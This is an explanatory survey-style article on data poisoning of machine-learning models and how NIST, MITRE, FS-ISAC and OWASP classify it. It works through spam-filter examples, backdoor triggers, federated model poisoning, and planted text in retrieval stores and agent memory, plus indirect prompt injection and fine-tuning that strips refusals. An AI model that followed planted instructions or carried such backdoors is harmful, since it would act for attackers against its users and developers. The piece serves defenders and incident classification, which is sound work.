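# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning and how they are classified (2025–2026)

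## How models learn from data, and how attacks on them are described

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. Because a model learns its rules from examples, rather than following rules written by a programmer as ordinary software does, anyone who can add, alter or remove examples can influence what it does. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list real attacks on a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but say such attacks are difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

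Three published taxonomies provide names for such attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and standards, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. MITRE, an American not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a knowledge base called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) for security teams who need to describe an attack on an AI system step by step. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a membership body through which banks, insurers and other financial firms share intelligence about cyber threats, wrote its taxonomy for those firms.

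The terms in this section come from machine learning and computer security. A spam filter can serve as an example for nearly all of them.

### Training a spam filter

A spam filter learns from old emails. Each email is a training sample, and each carries a label, "spam" or "legitimate". The whole collection is the training set. After training, the filter predicts a label for each new email.

Most models learn by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the labels. Write θ for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), f for the filter that those parameters produce, xᵢ for the i-th email and yᵢ for its label. Training looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

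L(θ) = ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

A common choice for ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. If the filter rates an email 90% likely to be spam and the label is "spam", the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If someone has changed the label to "legitimate", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, which is about 22 times as large. Training will adjust θ to reduce that loss, and the filter will then rate similar emails as less likely to be spam. The sum doesn't include where each sample came from, so an attacker who inserts 50 samples adds 50 terms, which training reduces in the same way as the terms from genuine samples.

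SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), learns by a simpler method than minimising a loss, but it has the same weakness. It scores each word by how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message to mark it as spam, legitimate or "unsure". The researchers assumed that a company retrains its filter every week on the mail its staff receive, so anyone who can email the company can add a sample to the training set. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends junk emails full of ordinary words, in one version an entire English dictionary of 98,568 entries. The company correctly labels these emails as spam, so after the next retraining the filter counts each of those words as slightly stronger evidence of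 spam and starts to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox.

This attack changes the spam filter itself, rather than rewording spam until it gets through, as attackers usually do. It alters no labels, so it fits what researchers later named a clean-label attack, a form of poisoning in which the attacker cannot change the labels and each poisoned sample therefore looks correctly labelled. Nelson and colleagues treated this restriction as a handicap they had placed on their attacker. Someone who could also get emails labelled as legitimate might do more harm, such as letting spam into the inbox.

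A filter's makers measure how good it is by holding back some labelled emails as a test set and counting its errors on them. For the dictionary attack, the Berkeley group split their emails into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used as the test set. The test set matters for classifying attacks because it exposes some and misses others. A filter that has become worse at everything will score badly, and Vassilev and colleagues note that routinely monitoring accuracy usually reveals this kind of damage. An attack on one particular email that the victim will receive later may barely change the score.

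A filter built today might well start from a model that can already handle English. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, often by predicting how a text continues. The data needs no labels because the next word in the text serves as the answer. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller collection for a particular job, in this case labelled emails. An attacker can target the data used at either stage. Developers scrape pre-training text from a wide range of public websites, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the web domains on a dataset's list and replace its content. Fine-tuning data may come from many human contributors, any of whom could be hostile. Downloading a pre-trained model from an untrusted source adds another risk. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues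 (2022), describes a set-up in which fine-tuning changes only the final classifying layer and leaves the part of the model that turns an email into numbers as it was when downloaded.

### What an attacker can violate

Computer security sorts attacks by what they damage, and the literature on machine learning has taken over the habit. An availability violation deprives people of timely and reliable use of a system. An integrity violation makes the system work against its purpose and produce the outputs that the attacker wants. A privacy violation leaks information, either about the training data or about the model itself. (For systems that generate text or images NIST adds a fourth heading, misuse, for attempts to get round the owner's restrictions.)

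The dictionary attack is clearly an availability violation, because the filter misclassifies so much legitimate mail that the victim turns it off. The second attack in the 2008 paper is harder to classify. A dishonest contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid, so he sends the customer junk emails containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. After retraining, the filter blocks the bid but treats most other mail as before. The attacker doesn't need to know the bid's exact text. When only 30% of the words were guessed correctly, the attack still changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails.

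Nelson and colleagues called this an availability violation too, because their scheme counts lost legitimate mail as a loss of availability and limits integrity violations to spam that gets through. Vassilev and colleagues classify damage to the whole model as an availability violation and a changed prediction on a few chosen inputs as an integrity violation. Cinà and colleagues also put targeted poisoning under integrity. The contractor's attack is therefore an availability violation under the 2008 scheme but an integrity violation under the newer ones. The newer usage is safer to follow, but readers of an older paper should check how it uses these terms before adopting its labels.

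Privacy violations are a recent addition to the classification of poisoning attacks. When Cinà and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no poisoning attack that violated a model's privacy, and they left the category out of their overview diagram. The 2025 NIST taxonomy links poisoning to privacy in two places. It cites work in which poisoning made it easier to infer a general property of the training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute, and its index for generative AI lists backdoor poisoning among the privacy compromises. Reported poisoning attacks that aim to leak data are therefore unusual, but it is correct to classify them as privacy attacks.

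### What an attacker knows

Papers also describe attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing, and may only be able to send inputs to the model and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model but not its training data.

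White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers assume them because a defence that works against the strongest attacker should also work against weaker ones. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assume the attacker can see the victim's training data. They concede that this is generally unrealistic, but point out that a real attacker could collect substitute data from the same kind of source. An attacker targeting the spam filter could gather emails like the company's, train its own copy of the filter on them, and design the attack against that copy.

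Researchers differ on what to call that last manoeuvre. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under gray-box attacks. Cinà and colleagues recognise only two levels of attacker knowledge and call it a "black-box transfer" attack, while acknowledging that it assumes partial knowledge of the data or the model. The dictionary attack is also classified inconsistently. The NIST taxonomy describes it as white-box, but the researchers who devised it say the attacker may know nothing about the victim's mail except its language. An attacker who understands how SpamBayes scores words but has never seen the training data is a gray-box attacker by NIST's own definition. Incident reports are better when they first state what the attacker knew (the algorithm, the data, the parameters, the future inputs) and then add the white-, gray- or black-box label.

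### How much of the data the attacker controls

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of all training samples, with the poisoned ones included in the total. In the dictionary attack the researchers added 101 attack emails to 10,000 others:

101 ÷ (10,000 + 101) = 0.01, or 1%

At that rate, they judged, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. Cinà and colleagues classify poisoning of up to 10% of the training set as small and up to 30% as medium, so 1% is low by the field's standards.

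The figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, as Nelson and colleagues admit, because an email containing a dictionary is very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the 204 attack emails in the version that drew its vocabulary from Usenet discussion groups contained about 6.4 times as many words and word-like strings as the entire original training set. Counted by words, the attacker had supplied roughly 86% of the material. Two poisoning rates are comparable only if their samples are about the same size, so a rate counted in documents cannot be compared with one counted in sentences or images.

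### The three families and the first attacks

An untargeted attack poisons the training data to worsen a model's overall performance. A targeted attack poisons it to change the model's output on chosen inputs, which the attacker does not alter at test time. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger (a pattern, phrase or property chosen by the attacker) and behave normally otherwise.

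The dictionary attack belongs to the first family, which other writers call availability or indiscriminate poisoning, and the attack on the rival's bid belongs to the second. A spam filter with a backdoor would handle everyday mail correctly but let through any message that contained a certain odd phrase, even obvious junk. This attacker has to both tamper with the training data and later send a message containing the phrase.

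The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues published *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*. It targeted systems that learn to recognise computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. One such system, Polygraph, collected suspicious network traffic and extracted a signature, the fragments of data common to every copy of a worm, which a firewall could use to recognise it. Its designers had reported that it coped even when 80% of the suspicious traffic was noise, meaning traffic that did not come from the worm. That held for accidental noise, but Perdisci and colleagues simulated a worm that sent a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shared misleading fragments with that copy and lacked the fragments common to every copy. With one decoy per copy, only 50% of the traffic was noise, yet Polygraph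 could no longer reliably produce a useful signature. The 2008 attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter downloaded more than 700,000 times, required the attacker to control a far smaller share of the samples. Both attacks degraded a security tool until it was of little use. Vassilev and colleagues count BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that Gu and colleagues published in 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

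## Deciding whether an attack is data poisoning

The attacks on Polygraph and SpamBayes are data poisoning by any definition, because the attacker planted examples in the data from which each system learned. People also use the term for newer cases that are harder to classify: false documents in a chatbot's reference library, tampered model files, and images that artists alter to spoil them for AI companies. Whether these count as data poisoning depends partly on the definition used.

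### Four definitions side by side

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), in wording dated 31 July 2026, also includes removing samples, changing labels, and manipulating feedback or data collection. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) describes a poisoning attack as intentional tampering with an AI system to change its decisions. The target can be the pre-training data, the fine-tuning data or the model itself.

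OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for large language models. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, so that software can find passages with similar meanings.

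| What happens | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | FS-ISAC | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds or alters training samples | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Someone removes training samples | Not in the definition | Data poisoning | Poisoning | Not mentioned, though "manipulated" would cover it |
| Someone manipulates feedback or data collection | In the examples, not in the definition | Data poisoning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
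| Someone alters the model directly | Model poisoning | Separate entries | Poisoning | Same entry |
| Someone plants text in a retrieval store | Indirect prompt injection | Outside the entry on training data | Stored prompt injection | Unclear |
| Bad data gets in by accident | Out of scope | Outside the entry | Not poisoning | Listed as a risk |

Suppose an attacker gets into the spam filter's archive and deletes every legitimate email that mentions an invoice. The only emails left that mention invoices are spam, so the retrained filter blocks legitimate ones. The attacker hasn't inserted or modified any samples, so the NIST definition, read literally, doesn't apply. The glossary in the same document has a looser definition, which requires only that the adversary control part of the training data. It makes little sense to treat deletion as a different kind of attack, and MITRE and FS-ISAC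 both include it in data poisoning.

The difference over feedback and data collection is smaller than the wording suggests. Vassilev and colleagues say attackers can also poison the human feedback that developers use to tune chatbots. They also describe attacks on intrusion detectors at industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on readings from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can teach the detector to overlook a real attack later, without needing to open the dataset.

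FS-ISAC puts data and model poisoning under one heading, so when a bank that uses its scheme reports a "poisoning attack", the training data may be clean and the model file altered. FS-ISAC's threat tree even lists model inversion, in which the attacker only queries a model to infer what was in its training data. OWASP's entry is also broad and includes malware hidden in model files.

Three questions, asked in order, settle most cases. The first is whether the change was deliberate, which excludes accidents. The second is whether it altered what the model had learned, which excludes attacks on a model that has finished learning. The third is whether the attacker worked through the data, which is data poisoning, or directly on the parameters, which is model poisoning.

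### Was the change deliberate?

Training sets contain many wrong labels and outdated facts that nobody put there on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy, and FS-ISAC puts unrepresentative training data under a separate heading, biases. OWASP is less strict. It defines data poisoning in terms of manipulation, but its list of risks includes unverified training data and users who unknowingly type in confidential information.

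Distinguishing accidental errors from deliberate poisoning is useful for defence as well as for assigning blame, because a cleaning method that works on ordinary errors may be useless against an attacker who has studied it. Polygraph, for instance, could handle accidental noise but not decoys built to mislead it.

Data poisoning also requires an intention to affect a model. A satirist who publishes a false news story acts deliberately, but hasn't poisoned anything if a web crawler later collects the story for a training set. Someone who publishes the same story in the hope that chatbots will learn to repeat it has at least attempted data poisoning. The two texts could be identical, so an investigator needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as who controlled the website and what they knew about the crawl. Without that evidence, "contaminated training data, cause unknown" is a better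 entry in an incident report than "data poisoning".

Developers sometimes deliberately alter their own training data. In adversarial training, they add correctly labelled inputs designed to fool the model, so that it learns to resist them. To check whether a model leaks its training data, they may insert "canaries", artificial records that are easy to recognise, and see whether the model reproduces them. These changes aren't attacks, because the developer wants them. To count as data poisoning, a change must therefore be both deliberate and made without the developer's consent.

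Artists' protective tools meet that condition. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an image so that it looks much the same to people, but an image generator trained on it learns the wrong associations. One can reasonably object to calling this an attack, because the artist alters only their own work and publishes it on their own page, and the AI company chooses to copy it. Defining the artist as an "adversary" seems to favor the company in a dispute about copyright.

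The mechanism is still data poisoning, because someone deliberately alters samples so that a model will learn something its developer doesn't want. Vassilev and colleagues call artists' tools of this kind data poisoning tools, while acknowledging their protective purpose and warning that malicious users could use them for other purposes. None of the four definitions makes an exception for a good motive. "Protective data poisoning" is a fair description whether or not the artist was entitled to do it, but it applies in full only once a model has trained on the images.

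### Did the attack change what the model had learned?

An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model to cause an error but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it is not data poisoning. As an example, Vassilev and colleagues cite ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people in masks and others with deepfakes or pictures of someone else. They also cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector was uncertain about, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image.

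Sending malicious input to a deployed model could become data poisoning if the system learns from that input. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released in 2016, updated itself in real time from its conversations, so users who sent it abuse were supplying training data. The same messages sent to a chatbot with fixed parameters would affect only that conversation. Before deciding between evasion and poisoning, an investigator should find out whether the operator retrains the model on live inputs, and when it last did so.

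A backdoor attack can look like evasion because the attacker has to present a doctored input at test time. But a backdoor depends on earlier tampering, which evasion doesn't need. If a copy of the model trained on trusted data makes the same mistake on the same input, evasion is the more likely explanation.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they receive instructions and information in the same stream of text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model will read during a task. A model asked to summarise the page may follow those instructions instead. The attack changes only what the model reads for that request, so the next user, whose request involves a different page, gets the ordinary behaviour.

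Agents, which are programs that let a model use tools and act in several steps, offer more places to hide such text. Some keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions and read them again later. They also read descriptions that explain what each tool does. Text planted in either place can influence the agent for weeks, which makes it feel like something the agent has learned. But the text still reaches the model as part of a prompt, and deleting it removes the direct influence. (Any notes the agent wrote under that influence have to go too.)

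The names for attacks on an agent's memory and tools are confusing. FS-ISAC classifies malicious instructions in a third-party tool as indirect prompt injection. MITRE lists "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning" separately from "Training Data Poisoning" and mentions it alongside prompt injection as a way to make an agent waste resources. "Agent-context poisoning" is a clearer general term for planted memories and tool descriptions. If a developer later fine-tunes a model on the agent's stored notes, any planted notes become training data, and the attack then counts as data poisoning.

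### Is tampering with a retrieval store data poisoning?

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a retrieval store, a collection of documents kept outside the model, for the passages that best match a question. It adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack called PoisonedRAG, which plants text in the store so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answers to particular questions. Another attack, Phantom, needs only one planted document, and neither attack changes the model's weights.

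The case for calling an attack on a retrieval store data poisoning is stronger than most definitions suggest. Much as in an attack on training data, the attacker plants false material in a collection that the victim trusts, and a single web page could end up in both a training set and a retrieval store. The effect lasts as long as the document does and reaches everyone who asks the relevant question. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, but that alone can't disqualify it, because a nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to change. It classifies a new email by looking up the most similar labelled examples it has stored, and corrupting those examples is plainly data poisoning.

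The comparison is imperfect, however, because a nearest-neighbour classifier's stored examples are the model, and it can't classify anything without them. A language model can still write without its retrieval store, and it receives the store's contents the same way it receives a user's question.

Clean-up also differs between retrieval tampering and training-data poisoning. Once the operator deletes a tampered document and any cached copies, the model stops using it. MITRE notes that the effects of poisoned training data may persist after the data is no longer accessible, so the developer may have to retrain the model. OWASP recommends keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, which many retrieval systems use to store embeddings, because the operator can then adjust the information without retraining the whole model.

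The usual measurements of data poisoning also don't work well for documents planted in a retrieval store. One planted document among a million is 0.0001% of the store, but if it is the only passage retrieved for a question, it supplies all the outside information the model has for its answer. Testing the model's accuracy without the store wouldn't detect the attack, because the model is unchanged.

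OWASP's mention of "embedding" data can be read either way, so what the victim did with the altered text is a better guide. The attack is data poisoning if the victim used the text to train the model that produces the embeddings, but not if the victim only converted the text into embeddings and stored them. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, a guide from a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, interprets OWASP's 2025 list as extending data poisoning to retrieval from external sources. That reading is possible, but OWASP has a separate entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which deals with retrieval systems.

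On balance, the practical differences justify a separate name, and "retrieval-store poisoning" identifies where the damage is. A team that hears only "data poisoning" may spend weeks retraining a sound model while the false document stays in place. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by what the attacker controls, in this case the material a model reads while running, and classify these attacks as indirect prompt injection. That isn't an ideal name, because a planted document may contain false facts and no instructions. An incident report can give the plain description first and the NIST category after it.

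### Did the attacker work through the data or on the parameters?

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines all the clients' changes into a new version of the model. A malicious client can corrupt its own records and then train as instructed, which is data poisoning, or it can ignore its records and make up the changes it sends, which is model poisoning.

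Making up the changes gives the attacker more power. Suppose the server takes a plain average over 100 clients. If training on corrupted records makes one client report a change of 0.5 in some parameter, the shared model moves by

0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.005

A client that invents its report can claim a change of 50, which moves the shared model by 0.5. But Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker usually needs to control a large percentage of the clients to degrade the whole model this way, and that most backdoors fade unless the malicious clients keep taking part regularly. Servers can try to identify and exclude suspicious updates, but a determined attacker can design updates that pass these checks. Limiting the size of each update helps to some extent but usually reduces accuracy.

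In federated learning, the server receives only the clients' updates, so it may be unable to tell whether a client poisoned its training data or altered the update directly. An implausibly large update suggests the latter, which is model poisoning. A modest one could result from either, and this ambiguity should be noted in the report.

Downloaded models cause similar confusion, because an attacker often uses doctored data to build a bad model. The classification depends on whether the attacker supplied data for someone else to train on or supplied the finished model. In TrojNN, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as model poisoning, the attacker takes a finished network, works out a suitable trigger from it, and retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger. The victim receives the altered network and never trains on the doctored data. If an honest developer instead unknowingly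 trains on poisoned web pages and publishes the resulting model, the people who download it are indirect victims of data poisoning.

An attacker may also tamper with the training code. The Dropout Attack manipulates the randomness used in training to make the model do worse on chosen classes, without changing any training samples. Vassilev and colleagues count this as model poisoning too, since their glossary's definition of that term includes changes to the training process.

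The test works poorly when a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples that teach their own copy of a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The change is deliberate, unwelcome to the provider, and made through training data, so it counts as data poisoning under the test. But the customer is supposed to choose the data and gets exactly the model they want. A better term is "fine-tuning circumvention", which Vassilev and colleagues use for this case and associate with control over the model.

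Finally, an attacker can tamper with a model file without changing the parameters the model learned, so this kind of attack is not data poisoning. MITRE has an entry for malware embedded in model files, and in July 2026 it added another for changes to the templates and built-in instructions that some files include alongside the parameters. Such changes can add hidden instructions to every later request. Some of these attacks may be called model poisoning, because Vassilev and colleagues and FS-ISAC both define that term to include malicious code that a supplier adds to a model.

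### Cases and verdicts

| Case | Data poisoning? | Reason, or better name |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder deletes training emails to skew a spam filter | Yes | Removing samples changes what the filter learns |
| An attacker feeds false ratings or sensor readings into later training | Yes | The attacker corrupts the data as the developer collects it |
| Mislabelled or outdated records get into a training set by mistake | No | Accidental contamination |
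| A crawler collects a satirical article for a training set | No | The author wasn't trying to influence a model |
| A developer adds canaries or adversarial examples | No | The developer wants the change |
| An artist publishes images altered with Nightshade | Yes, once a model trains on them | Protective data poisoning |
| A person in a mask fools a face recognition service | No | Evasion |
| Users try to corrupt a chatbot that learns from its conversations | Yes | With fixed parameters, the same messages would be prompting |
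| A web page contains hidden instructions for a language model | No | Indirect prompt injection |
| An attacker plants false documents in a retrieval store | No, unless a model also trains on them | Retrieval-store poisoning |
| An attacker plants text in an agent's memory or a tool description | No, unless a model later trains on it | Agent-context poisoning |
| A federated client corrupts its own records and trains on them | Yes | The harm passes through training data |
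| A federated client invents the update it sends | No | Model poisoning |
| An attacker publishes a model with a backdoor | No | Model poisoning, even if the attacker used doctored data to build it |
| An honest developer publishes a model trained on poisoned web pages | Yes | The attacker supplied data, not a model |
| An attacker alters the training code | No | Model poisoning |
| A customer fine-tunes away a model's refusals | No | Fine-tuning circumvention |
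| A model file contains malware or altered prompt templates | No | Tampering with the model file |

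## Choosing a family: how recent surveys divide the attacks

Once a case counts as data poisoning, it is usually assigned to one of three families: untargeted, targeted or backdoor. But some surveys sort attacks by how the attacker alters the data or when the tampering happens, and their authors often use the same words to mean different things. Someone who copies "targeted" from a paper into an incident report may therefore record a meaning the paper's authors didn't intend.

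### The checklist behind the three families

Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from 15 years of research, mostly on image classifiers. They described about 45 attacks in terms of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, and matched them with more than 70 defences. Their scheme is most useful to someone who has identified an attack and wants to know which defences might stop it. Alina Oprea co-wrote both this survey and the NIST taxonomy, which has similar families.

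They classify the attacker's goal by the security violation (availability, integrity or privacy) and by two kinds of specificity. Attack specificity is whether the attacker wants the model to get particular inputs wrong or any inputs. Error specificity is whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Suppose a filter sorts mail into inbox, promotions and spam folders. A contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in spam has chosen both the input and the error. If the promotions folder would suit him equally well, he has chosen only the input.

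An attacker's knowledge has three parts: the training data, the model and the test inputs. Earlier researchers rarely stated whether the attacker knew the test inputs, but Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks depend on this knowledge. In two well-known attacks on image classifiers, researchers designed the poisoned samples around particular test images and then measured success on those same images. In practice, a camera would capture the object in different light or from another angle, and the attack might fail.

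Capability covers how much data the attacker controls, what they can change in it, and who trains the model. The victim may train a model from scratch, fine-tune a downloaded one, or pay an outside company to do the training. A dishonest company would struggle to pass off an inaccurate model, because the customer would test it and send it back. An availability attack in this setting therefore has to cause a different kind of damage. For example, "sponge poisoning" makes the model slower to answer. Cinà and colleagues classify several attacks that deliver a doctored model, including TrojNN, as backdoor poisoning, although they are model poisoning by the test in the previous section.

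An attack's strategy is its method, such as changing labels or slightly altering images. Only backdoor attacks also have a test-time strategy, the trigger.

Only two entries in this checklist determine an attack's family. Attack specificity separates untargeted from targeted attacks, and the test-time change separates backdoor attacks from both.

### Surveys built for other purposes

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, thought that terms from image classification didn't fully fit models that write text. They selected 65 papers on poisoning language models and recorded 34 traits of each. Instead of families they use four "specifications", which describe the choices an attacker makes:

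- the poison set, meaning the samples the attacker selects;
- the trigger function, meaning how the attacker alters those samples;
- the poison behaviour, meaning what the attacker wants the model to do;
- the deployment, meaning whether the attacker supplies data or a finished model, and whether they also alter inputs at test time.

A separate list of metrics covers how well the attack works, including its success rate, its effect on normal performance and how long it survives further training. The survey lists six metrics in one place and seven in another, apparently because hiding the poisoned data and hiding the damage to the model can count as one or two. The scheme suits researchers who want to compare experiments, and it helped its authors find gaps, such as the near absence of work on poisoning by deletion.

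The scheme has no category for targeted attacks separate from backdoors. If the attacker doesn't alter the test input, Fendley and colleagues say the attack has an "identity trigger", a function that returns its input unchanged. This is mathematically tidy, but a reader has to look up the deployment entry to tell which of the three families an attack belongs to.

Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) object that an earlier overview described only three types of attack. Their paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models*, lists seventeen in four groups.

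| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Label manipulation | Label flipping, targeted poisoning, clean-label attacks |
| Data injection | Outlier injection, backdoor attacks, gradient ascent, availability attacks, integrity attacks, data obfuscation, false data injection |
| Feature space manipulation | Feature collision, subpopulation attacks, poisoning with generated data, replica injection, semantic poisoning, constructive interference |
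| Relationship manipulation | Causal poisoning |

They illustrate each type with a public dataset of breast tumour measurements, in which every record is labelled "benign" or "malignant". In replica injection, for example, the attacker copies genuine benign records many times, which biases the model towards "benign". Every record is accurate, so an auditor checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

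Many of the list's types overlap, though, which is a serious weakness in a classification. The formulas for clean-label attacks, feature collision and integrity attacks all describe samples that look malignant but have the label "benign". Srivastava and colleagues say integrity attacks would make the model call benign tumours malignant, but training on such samples should push it towards the opposite mistake. Most of the extra types are methods, and an attacker could use several of them for the same goal, so they don't show that three families are too few.

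In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) group attacks by the stage at which they occur: data collection and preparation, training, testing and evaluation, or deployment and monitoring. The survey, which is separate from the similarly titled NIST document, pairs the attacks at each stage with defences and links them to standards such as MITRE ATLAS. It therefore suits an organisation that has to decide which team should guard against which attacks.

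Some attacks appear at more than one stage. Tekeste and colleagues discuss backdoors under data collection, where the attacker poisons samples, and again under training, where the attacker tampers with the model or its supply chain. They cite some of the same research in both places, so a stage-by-stage count of backdoor attacks would include some of them twice.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also divides attacks by stage, but its stages are those of tuning a language model. It places the poisoning of instruction data, the examples that teach a model to follow requests, among attacks made during tuning. Tekeste and colleagues would put the same poisoned samples under data collection. The two schemes are compatible, but a stage name in an incident report is ambiguous unless the report also names the scheme.

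*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they start from data or a model and which of the two they affect. It classes both poisoning and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, as "data-to-model" attacks. A jailbreak doesn't change what the model has learned, so this class is much wider than data poisoning. The scheme is better for studying how attacks interact than for classifying data poisoning. For example, poisoning can make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training set, and a backdoor can make it harder to copy a model by querying it.

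### Three meanings of "targeted"

Cinà and colleagues treat targeted attacks and backdoor attacks as separate families. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides attacks into only two kinds, indiscriminate and targeted, and gives backdoors as the example of targeted attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists targeted, untargeted and backdoor poisoning as three main types, but adds that backdoor poisoning can count as a specialised subset of targeted poisoning.

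The wider usage is reasonable, since a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. But it hides a difference that matters to the victim. After a targeted attack in the narrower sense, the model gets the chosen input wrong without further action by the attacker. A backdoor also needs the trigger to be in the input, so a defender has a second chance to stop the attack by filtering out such inputs.

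The wider usage also changes attack counts. If a company recorded four untargeted, three targeted and three backdoor poisoning incidents, it had three "targeted" attacks under the narrow usage and six under the wide one, which includes backdoor attacks.

Fendley and colleagues use "targeted" in yet another sense, for attacks in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. If any wrong label will do, they call the attack untargeted. Cinà and colleagues would call this distinction error specificity. It concerns the output, whereas they use "targeted" for a distinction about the input.

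The two meanings lead to different success rates. Suppose an attacker poisons the filter with three folders and tests it on 200 emails that belong in the inbox. The filter puts 120 in spam, 50 in promotions and 30 in the inbox. If any mistake counts as a success, the rate is

(120 + 50) ÷ 200 = 85%

If the attacker wanted the emails in spam, it is

120 ÷ 200 = 60%

With only two folders, the rates would be the same, because every email not sent to the inbox would go to spam. The two meanings are therefore easy to confuse in work on spam filters and other two-way classifiers.

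The surveys can disagree about whether the same attack is targeted. Cinà and colleagues class the dictionary attack on SpamBayes as untargeted, but an attacker who specifically wanted legitimate mail labelled "spam" would have a targeted objective under the formula in Fendley and colleagues. When a paper reports a targeted attack, the reader should check whether "targeted" refers to a chosen input, a chosen output or a backdoor.

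### Label flipping and clean labels

Label flipping changes the labels of training samples but not the samples themselves. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* gives it as an example of an indiscriminate attack, which makes this method look like a goal. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes attacks ranging from label flipping, which worsens overall performance, to backdoors.

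Cinà and colleagues treat label flipping as a method, which is more accurate. They describe attacks that flip labels to damage a model in general. They also describe an attack on a subpopulation, or group of similar inputs, which they classify as targeted and which can work by flipping labels within that group. Many backdoor attacks also change the labels of samples after adding a trigger to them. An investigator therefore can't infer an attacker's goal from flipped labels alone.

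The surveys agree even less on where to put the opposite restriction, clean labels. Srivastava and colleagues list clean-label attacks under label manipulation, although the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. Tekeste and colleagues group them with targeted attacks in a family called "targeted or clean-label poisoning". That grouping reflects some influential research in which correctly labelled images caused particular mistakes, but the two properties don't always occur together. The dictionary attack had clean labels but wasn't targeted, and the subpopulation attack is targeted but may use flipped labels.

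*SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, avoids the problem by using two axes. One separates untargeted from targeted attacks, and the other separates label-flipping from clean-label attacks. If backdoors have their own row, the attacks that Cinà and colleagues describe fill every cell:

| Family | The attacker changes labels | The attacker leaves labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Mislabels samples so that the model makes more mistakes overall | Alters a large share of the training images imperceptibly, with the same result |
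| Targeted | Mislabels samples from one subpopulation | Alters images so that the model confuses them with one chosen test image |
| Backdoor | Adds a trigger to samples and gives them a chosen label | Adds a faint trigger to samples that already have that label |

Label control and family are therefore independent, and a record needs to include both. Some attacks alter samples as well as labels, so the label column doesn't show whether the attacker changed the samples.

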